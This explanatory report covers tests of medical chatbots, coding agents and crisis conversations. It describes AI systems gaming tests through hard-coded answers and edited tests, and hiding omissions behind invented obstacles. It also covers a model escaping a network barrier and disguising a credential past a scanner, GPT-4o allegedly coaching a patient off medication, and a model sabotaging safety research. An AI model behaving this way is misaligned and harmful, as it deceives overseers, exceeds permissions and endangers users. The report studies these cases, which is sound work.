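The result is relevant to public advice because MAI-DxO had to choose its own questions, a skill that would have helped many of Bean's participants. It shows that AI can reach diagnoses most generalists miss when its questions get clear answers. Those answers came from another AI agent rather than a patient. The agent retrieved them from the case records, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that the agent could generate an answer if the record did not contain one.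 Unlike a patient, the agent does not forget when a pain began or leave out a symptom from embarrassment. In Bean's study, replacing people with an AI made the same chatbots look much more useful than they were.

The emergency cases came from patients who had been admitted to hospital and had a final diagnosis, so they can't show how often the system would needlessly alarm someone with a minor illness, as ChatGPT Health often did. The score also didn't cover anything beyond the diagnosis, but someone at home has to decide whether to call an ambulance.

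Between April and November 2025, Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, with real patients who had booked an urgent primary care appointment at a Boston hospital. Before the appointment, they talked to AMIE about their symptoms and history, and it suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for their doctor. Doctors watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that they stopped none of the 98 conversations analysed, found one hallucination and clarified medical points in five cases.

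This is good evidence that a chatbot can take a medical history safely under supervision, so the first of the two losses in Bean's study may be avoidable. The hospital study did not test the second, because its patients already had an appointment and did not have to decide alone what to do. It also had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and received funding from Google's parent company, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out. It therefore cannot show whether the gap has narrowed for people who ask a chatbot for advice at home.

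### The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death

More than 300 million people now ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*. Many ask during long, personal conversations. When OpenAI first tested a separate area for health questions, over 70% of participants asked theirs elsewhere in ChatGPT because switching was too much trouble.

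A lawsuit filed on 27 October 2026 concerns advice that GPT-4o allegedly gave over months to Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon software engineer. Wan had had epilepsy since she was 14 and died in February 2026. Her parents allege that the chatbot drew up a day-by-day plan to take her from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine, her seizure medication, to none in about 25 days. No doctor had approved the plan. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes further allegations that the chatbot advised her to hide the plan from her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. According to the complaint, the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

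The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. She expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times and described confusion, lost time and feelings similar to her past seizures, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). The chatbot reportedly told her she was "absolutely not to worry". If this account is right, the model had many warnings and still supported a dangerous decision, whereas models in Bean's study often lacked information. Its response resembles the flattery that OpenAI had tried to train out of GPT-4o a year earlier. A single-message test would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

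OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said Wan had used an older model, since withdrawn, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. The company had not yet answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported on it, and the allegations remain unproven.

The family's lawyers blame the specification. OpenAI's Model Spec makes its ban on reproducing copyrighted text a hard rule but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The lawyers argue in the complaint that advice on prescription drugs needed the same hard limit. A rule that broad could block harmless questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food. It would also need reliable enforcement, and GPT-4o often broke strict rules in Rhodes and Singer's tests.

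### What a better test would cost

A better test would give the chatbot to the kind of people who will use it and score what they decide to do. It would need a control group with access to ordinary sources, since the chatbot may replace a good public website. It would also need to include mild illnesses as well as emergencies, and to count advice that was too cautious separately from advice that was not cautious enough. As a cheaper first step, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose letting the model ask questions and answering them from a fixed script. This would test whether the model asks for the right information, but not whether a worried person understands its reply.

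Recruiting participants for such a test is cheap. Bean and colleagues paid theirs £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the data in just under eight weeks. The total cost was higher, because seven doctors prepared the scenarios and answers, and the researchers also ran pilot studies and paid for the models. But even several times the participants' pay would be a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

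Time is a bigger obstacle. The paper came out nearly 16 months after data collection ended, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app four days later. A developer that ran the test itself could use the results immediately, but it would have to repeat the test for each major update, which might delay the release by weeks.

If a dangerous answer occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a test needs about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Tests with real patients also need doctors to supervise them, and Google's took about eight months to cover 98 patients.

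A short trial would still miss harm that builds up over months. Developers can look for this harm in real use. OpenAI already runs automatic checks on health conversations, and reported that the share of answers flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% over two months. To find out whether users were harmed, it would have to ask consenting users what they did after the conversation and, where possible, compare this with their medical records. Users would lose some privacy, and the company would spend more than it would on checking the answers alone.

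## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Computer programs are much easier to test than medical advice, because a machine can run a program and check its output in seconds. Programmers depend on such tests when they use coding agents like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses another, until it gives a final answer. A long task can produce more code than anyone has time to read, so the programmer may check only whether the tests pass.

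Developers use similar tests to train the models. They give the model an old version of a real project with a known fault, ask it to repair the fault, and reward it if its code passes a set of tests. No human has to judge the result, so developers can repeat this across a huge number of tasks. But passing the tests is a proxy for repairing the fault, and a model can sometimes pass without repairing anything. This is specification gaming, or reward hacking, in a product that programmers use every day. Researchers often call it cheating, although the word need not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

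### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the tests check only [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [9, 7, 8]. One agent writes a real sorting procedure. Another writes a function that checks for these three lists and returns stored answers. Both pass every test, but the second function fails on [2, 1]. If the reward is the share of tests passed, both agents earn the maximum, so the training signal does not favour the real procedure.

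On a harder task, the shortcut earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. Suppose that honest attempts pass 20% of the time, that the shortcut always passes, and that the model initially takes it in 2% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 196 honest ones and all 20 shortcuts pass, so shortcuts make up about 9% of the rewarded attempts. The table shows how the shortcut's share of attempts would grow if the model used it in each round as often as it appeared among the previous round's successful attempts, and if honest attempts did not improve.

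| Round of training | Shortcuts on a hard task (honest attempts pass 20% of the time) | Shortcuts on an easy task (honest attempts pass 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 9% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 34% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 72% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 93% | 3.0% |

Real training changes a model more gradually, and honest attempts improve with practice. But training still pushes the model toward a shortcut whenever the shortcut passes more often than honest work, much as rewarding agreement can amplify flattery.

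*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of coding models, describes a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. In one case, the model was supposed to fix a bug in a testing tool using the bug report and the code. Instead, it installed a newer version of the tool and read the repaired code there. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cited in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), reports that reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

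### Why stricter tests help only in part

A fourth list that the agent cannot see would expose the stored answers. A better test would generate random lists and check that each result is in order and contains the same numbers as the original. But for most tasks, a right answer is harder to define than it is for sorting. An agent with access to the computer may also be able to edit the tests, change how they compare values or find the answer somewhere else.

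Zhao and colleagues measured what visible tests miss by giving agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined these features, as real users would. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely.

The most extreme result closely resembled the three stored answers. Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and returned them whenever it recognised a test. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.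 The software managing the run discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Choosing between versions by test results can therefore favour cheating even without further training.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database handled each type of query correctly and passed every visible test, but passed only 35% of the hidden tests because its parts did not share the necessary information. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. This definition is broad enough to include honest but incomplete programs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a narrower one because failing hidden tests does not by itself prove cheating.

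Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 percentage points, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed it on several others. The extra tests helped when the agent was capable of the work and lacked only a signal that it mattered, but they could widen the gap when the work was too difficult.

Developers can also remove the opportunities to cheat. The MiMo team built a separate agent to search its training tasks for leaked answers and other weaknesses. The team fixed the weaknesses and reran the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit. A more capable model might still find an exploit that the agent missed.

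### Cheating rates in 2025

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes some of the clearest early cases. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program it wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled the mechanism that measured its speed. METR asked o3 ten times whether such a plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the cheating.

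METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one task. The model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the scoring easier to bypass. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different software to run the model on them. METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other found, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

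On one task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs where METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. People attempting METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

A researcher usually has to read the code to decide whether a high score came from a clever solution or a trick. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by making tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, so the ideal pass rate was zero. They took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a test might require a sorting function to return [2, 1] unchanged. They instructed the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong.

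GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on repairs to real software when the researchers had changed one expected value, and 54% when they had added a test that directly contradicted another. On short, self-contained problems with one changed value, it passed 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 also wrote code that recognised a particular test or gave different answers to repeated questions. In one case it created a value that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

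These rates describe what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, which is rare in ordinary work. A test that contradicts the description is also ambiguous in practice, because a programmer may have changed the requirements and forgotten to update the description. Some agents may therefore have misread what the user wanted, although they had explicit instructions for handling a faulty test.

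Better instructions greatly reduced cheating in some settings. On short problems with contradictory tests, the wording that told agents to stop and explain the fault cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's to 33%. On the larger software tasks, GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end such a task by asking for human help, the rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. METR's instructions may have done so little because METR told o3 not to cheat without offering it another way to finish.

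Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without reducing legitimate performance, but agents could still recognise the tests. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on larger ones. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.1 did the opposite of what the task required and said this was to keep older software working, and the monitor accepted the excuse.

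### Whether cheating has become rarer

Some newer models cheat less, but progress has been uneven and cheating remains common on hard tasks. The 2026 tests differ in what they count. Cheating rates on *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, which it defined as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%.

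An independent test in November focused on difficult coding tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system, and ran each task three times. Gui had removed every later version of the code and blocked the internet, so the models could not find the answers. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history first and sometimes went on to search the whole computer. They rarely searched for answers to easy problems.

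Gui counted attempts to obtain an answer, none of which could succeed, so his results don't measure how often agents would deliver bad code. He argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers. He did not examine their training, but the MiMo team describes such a leak. Zhong and colleagues had found the opposite relationship with difficulty, with models cheating more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. But these versions could not be solved honestly, however easy the original task was.

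Comparing successive models from one developer gives a better idea of the trend. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test with difficult or impossible tasks. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious alerts as Sol and falsely claimed to have completed work much less often.

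The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in some respects. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after safety tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model described its actions less reliably and sometimes used outside tools without permission, even when this could be unsafe. It was also less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

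OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's safety report, quotes the finding that the two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes a low rate of cheating less reassuring.

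The measured rate of cheating can also fall because cheating has become harder to detect. METR warned in 2025 that developers who penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also train it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR recommended using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them.

### When cheating spreads beyond code

In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment suggesting that cheating on tests can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that scores for bad behaviour rose sharply on all of Anthropic's tests when the model learned to cheat. Nobody had trained it to do any of the other things the tests measured.

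In test scenarios, the model sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues. It also played down the danger when a user said a relative had drunk bleach. Inside Claude Code, it tried to undermine the researchers' efforts to stop reward hacking, according to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*. In another scenario, hackers offered to free the model from its restrictions in exchange for secret access to a system. It refused, but its written reasoning showed that it had weighed the opportunity against the risk of getting caught.

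The researchers think the model had already learned from its training text that cheating is wrong, so when training rewarded it for cheating, it learned more generally that bad behaviour was acceptable. This suggested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating on these tasks is allowed. The model then still cheated on the coding tasks but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic planned to stop treating reward hacking as strictly unethical in future training.

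In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the spread of bad behaviour and the remedy in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other scenarios, but runs with inoculation prompts showed about as much bad behaviour as runs without cheating. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the prompts in another replication, so the remedy may depend on the model or the details of the training.

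Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare the model before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model came to speak favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its combined score for bad behaviour was between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The model's stated opinion therefore poorly predicted how later training would change it.

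In both experiments, the researchers told the models how to cheat, which made cheating much easier than it would normally be. The models then cheated pervasively, and the most serious behaviour appeared in artificial scenarios. Anthropic's earlier public models had also learned some cheating in training, but their behaviour did not change so broadly. The experiments show that cheating can lead to other harmful behaviour under realistic training methods, but not that a coding agent which takes a shortcut at work is likely to give dangerous medical advice.

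### A long-running model at OpenAI

Tests on short tasks can miss problems that appear only when an agent works for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

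In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model as part of a public contest. The company told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier meant to keep it off the internet, then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The conflicting instructions made the error more likely but did not authorise the model to break through the barrier.

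Another task gave the model a reason to look for other systems' private solutions on the server that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the access credential to get past it. The model's comments and reasoning openly described what it was doing. OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence would not.

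OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions and can stop the session. When the company replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure because it covered only a small number of situations and the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions again.

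### GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance

In November 2026 OpenAI reported almost the opposite problem in GPT-6 Astra, a model already available to the public. On some safety research tasks, Astra did less than it could and did not tell the user. OpenAI staff first noticed this on 20 August 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings. Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist or it had created itself.

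OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that required the same technical work. The two versions differed only in the names, comments and documentation in the code, which presented the work as safety research in one version and as research to make models more capable in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and 16% in the capability versions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both. OpenAI then removed certain runs step by step to see what accounted for the gap.

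| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs in which Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs in which its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt therefore accompanied poor performance even when Astra never wrote that it would hold back. This is only a correlation, and the last step may also have removed the tasks that looked most dangerous. But telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which supports the idea that excessive caution was responsible. Several of the tasks resembled ones a model should refuse, such as training another model to evade monitoring.

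thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes figures from employees' everyday use of Codex. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These are minimum figures, because in most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, the reasoning contained no such decision. The monitors had not flagged those sessions either.

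The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders from that training scored quiet underperformance higher than an open refusal or a complete answer. This is the same kind of fault as rewarding three stored answers. However, OpenAI could not show that the grader caused the behaviour. One set of example answers also made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. Subtracting that set's effect from the finished model removed the gap, but this is not a normal training method and did not establish the cause.

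OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but could not exclude motives that did not appear in its reasoning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that the model was simply uncomfortable with tasks such as teaching other models to break rules. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that a well-aligned model would say it did not want to help. His objection holds even if the caution was well meant, because an open refusal lets the user reword the request or choose another tool, which they would not know to do after an undisclosed failure.

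### What reaches users

False reports caused documented harm in the Astra case. One OpenAI researcher was using the model to evaluate how AI might sabotage work. The project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. The researcher mainly lost time, but someone without another model for comparison might have concluded that the method did not work.

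Misleading reports of success are more dangerous when they conceal a defect in the finished software. An agent can truthfully report that every test passed and still deliver a database that fails when a customer combines two features. The risk is greatest in large projects, which are also the hardest to review. Zhao and colleagues found that, among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length. Code length explained only a fifth of the variation, though, so some small programs also had large gaps.

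Agents can also damage files or interrupt other work. Zhong and colleagues cite a programmer who complained that an assistant facing failed tests had "just casually deleted my test file". The long-running model at OpenAI tried to fix a frozen session with a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect, but the same command on a company's live system could have interrupted unrelated work.

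In 2025 METR considered the cheating it had seen relatively harmless, because the agents described it openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. Astra's unreported omissions are harder to notice. Programmers can make their tests read-only to protect them and keep some hidden to catch hard-coded answers. Detecting an invented obstacle requires a different check, such as giving the same task to another model or asking someone who knows the code whether the obstacle exists.

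## ChatGPT and people in crisis in long conversations

Chatbots can become less reliable during long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expresses suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that OpenAI had trained it not to give. On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his months of conversations with ChatGPT.

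OpenAI's rules clearly barred its models from giving self-harm instructions. Since early 2023, it had trained them to refuse such requests and respond with empathy. The models were also supposed to direct people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Separate classifiers block answers that break these rules, but OpenAI admitted that they had missed some, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was. The training and the classifiers could therefore both fail in the same conversation.

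### Why safeguards may weaken

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) suggests that training is part of the cause. Developers mostly train refusals on single requests, so a model has to generalise from those to the hundredth message of a conversation. This fits OpenAI's account, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on short conversations and one on long ones, and compare how they behave late in a conversation.

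There is better evidence that the content of a conversation can weaken safeguards. A chatbot writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so having partly agreed to something can make it more likely to agree further. Salmani and Lewis tested three openly available models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Another copy of each model played a user who kept pressing a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or about weapons. An automated classifier judged 85–100% of the first replies safe, but 38–61% of the sixth and 15–44% of the 51st.

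The simulated user's messages generally became less openly harmful as the conversation went on, but the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the replies depended on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, although a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim. The experiment is only indirect evidence about people in crisis, because the simulated user was trying to break the rules, neither request was about suicide, and the models were probably much smaller than those behind ChatGPT.

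Length alone does not seem to explain the decline. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents on inputs padded with up to 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), some of them random or irrelevant. With the padding, some models refused harmful requests more often and others less often.

A chatbot can also begin to overstep boundaries while comforting someone. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, had 50 simulated patients talk to three chatbots for up to 20 turns. The chatbots overstepped a boundary after 9.21 turns on average when patients followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 when patients adapted to the replies. Most often, the chatbot gave an absolute reassurance, such as promising that the patient would definitely be fine. This is much less serious than helping someone to harm themselves, but it could persuade a person not to seek care. The patients' messages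 also became more demanding with each turn, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of conversation length from that of pressure.

Another explanation is that the warning signs are spread over many messages. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer covering several AI companies, reports that all of these companies use at least filters that react to words about suicide or self-harm in a single message. Such a filter can miss a person who mentions sleeplessness one day, a loss the next and a feeling of being a burden a week later. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested chatbots with Stanford psychiatrists for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often responded well to a single clear message but missed symptoms that testers revealed gradually.

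Some failures come early, however. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes simulations informed by real cases of harm. In the simulations, responses became much worse at the most extreme stages of a crisis, but 54.8% of the harmful ones came in the first two stages, when people expressed distress only indirectly. A safeguard that worked equally well at every conversation length would therefore still miss people who had not yet said plainly what was wrong.

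### How small risks add up

Even without any weakening, a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of receiving at least one harmful reply is about 1% over 10 messages, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. Someone who sends 30 messages a day reaches 1,000 in about a month. This model could score 99.9% on a test of single replies, although most people who sent it 1,000 messages would receive at least one harmful reply.

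But real replies are not independent. Most conversations are about recipes or homework and carry almost no risk of this kind, while a few carry a lot. A harmful reply also stays in the conversation and can make another more likely. The table shows how much this matters in an invented example where each conversation has 1,000 replies and every row averages one harmful reply per conversation.

| How harmful replies occur | Conversations with at least one | Average number in those conversations |
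|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate everywhere | 63% | 1.6 |
| In runs of ten | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| Only in 1% of conversations, where one reply in ten is harmful | 1% | 100 |

If harmful replies cluster among certain users, fewer people receive one at a given average rate, but those who do receive many more. Those people may also be the ones in the most danger. The average rate may also rise during a conversation. If it started at 0.1% and climbed steadily to 1% by the thousandth reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be over 99%, even if the replies were otherwise independent. A developer therefore needs to know how failures are distributed between users and over time, as well as how many there are.

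### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI published its first estimates of these problems in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), two months after the Raine lawsuit. It estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The table also gives results for an updated GPT-5, which an automated grader compared with the August 2025 version and clinicians compared with GPT-4o.

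| Area | Weekly users | Messages | Compliant answers to hard cases, August → October | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and related emergencies | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, NPR applied the 0.15% to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and arrived at about 1.35 million people a week. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI reported the 900 million figure in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), four months after it reported the percentage. Many of the same people may also be counted in more than one week.

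The figure measures how often people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, not how often ChatGPT causes or worsens them. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change its estimates considerably, because a detector that misses fewer real cases usually raises more false alarms.

OpenAI measured the 91% score on more than 1,000 test cases chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. Such cases make it easier to see whether one model is better than another, but the score is not a success rate for real conversations. That rate depends on how common hard cases are in real use. If a model fails on 9% of hard cases and 0.1% of all others, it fails in about 0.2% of real crisis conversations when 1% of them are hard, and in about 4.6% when half are. OpenAI also estimated that non-compliant answers about suicide and self-harm had fallen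 by 65% in actual use, but it did not give the starting rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how many remained.

For long conversations, OpenAI wrote a separate set of difficult test cases based on real situations and reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". It is unclear whether this figure applies to each reply or to a whole conversation. If it applies to each reply and failures are independent, 95% reliability would mean a 64% chance of at least one failure in a conversation with 20 equally difficult moments. If it applies to the whole conversation, the chance would be under 5%. OpenAI describes the test as covering requests for instructions, so it provides little evidence about how the models respond to someone who gradually becomes more hopeless without asking for instructions.

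The automated grader also measured a larger improvement than the clinicians did. On psychosis and mania, the share of answers it graded non-compliant fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o. These figures are not directly comparable because the baselines and conversations differed. But OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o, so comparing against GPT-4o should have made the clinicians' figure larger. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its progress, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

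### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 answers to serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71–77% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians approving answers at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%.

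Disagreement among clinicians makes the behaviour harder to specify. On some questions, such as how soon to suggest a hotline to somebody who has just said that hotlines do not help, there may be no answer that all competent clinicians would accept. OpenAI still has to choose one, and its written guide makes that choice the model's target. A score of 91% means that the model's answers matched the guide in 91% of test cases, but a particular clinician might reject a fair number of those answers.

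Even though clinicians disagree about some answers, a specification can set firm limits where they agree and allow a range of responses elsewhere. OpenAI could also report separate scores for cases where its experts agreed and cases where they disagreed. A failure would be much stronger evidence of a fault if all the experts had agreed on the case.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI described changes aimed at risks that emerge slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless without the context of what the user said earlier, perhaps in another conversation. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier warning signs in the same conversation, and introduced safety summaries to carry information between conversations.

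A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes these short factual notes when a user has said something that may matter later. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then respond more carefully to a later request by withholding details, calming the situation or suggesting help. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long it should remain relevant. The notes are separate from the general memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers.

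OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the increases were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI did not report the rates of safe responses before or after the changes. If the 50% is a relative increase, the rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

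In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In later conversations, ChatGPT may act on an error in a summary, for instance by treating a novelist as someone in danger. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without summaries, so the summaries do not seem to have made ChatGPT noticeably worse for most people.

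The summaries also intrude on users' privacy. *AI and Suicide Prevention* points out that people expect confidentiality when they disclose suicidal thoughts, while prevention often requires sharing that information. Limiting what the summaries contain and how long they are kept reduces the intrusion, but summaries that expire too soon would not help detect a crisis that develops over months.

### Independent tests

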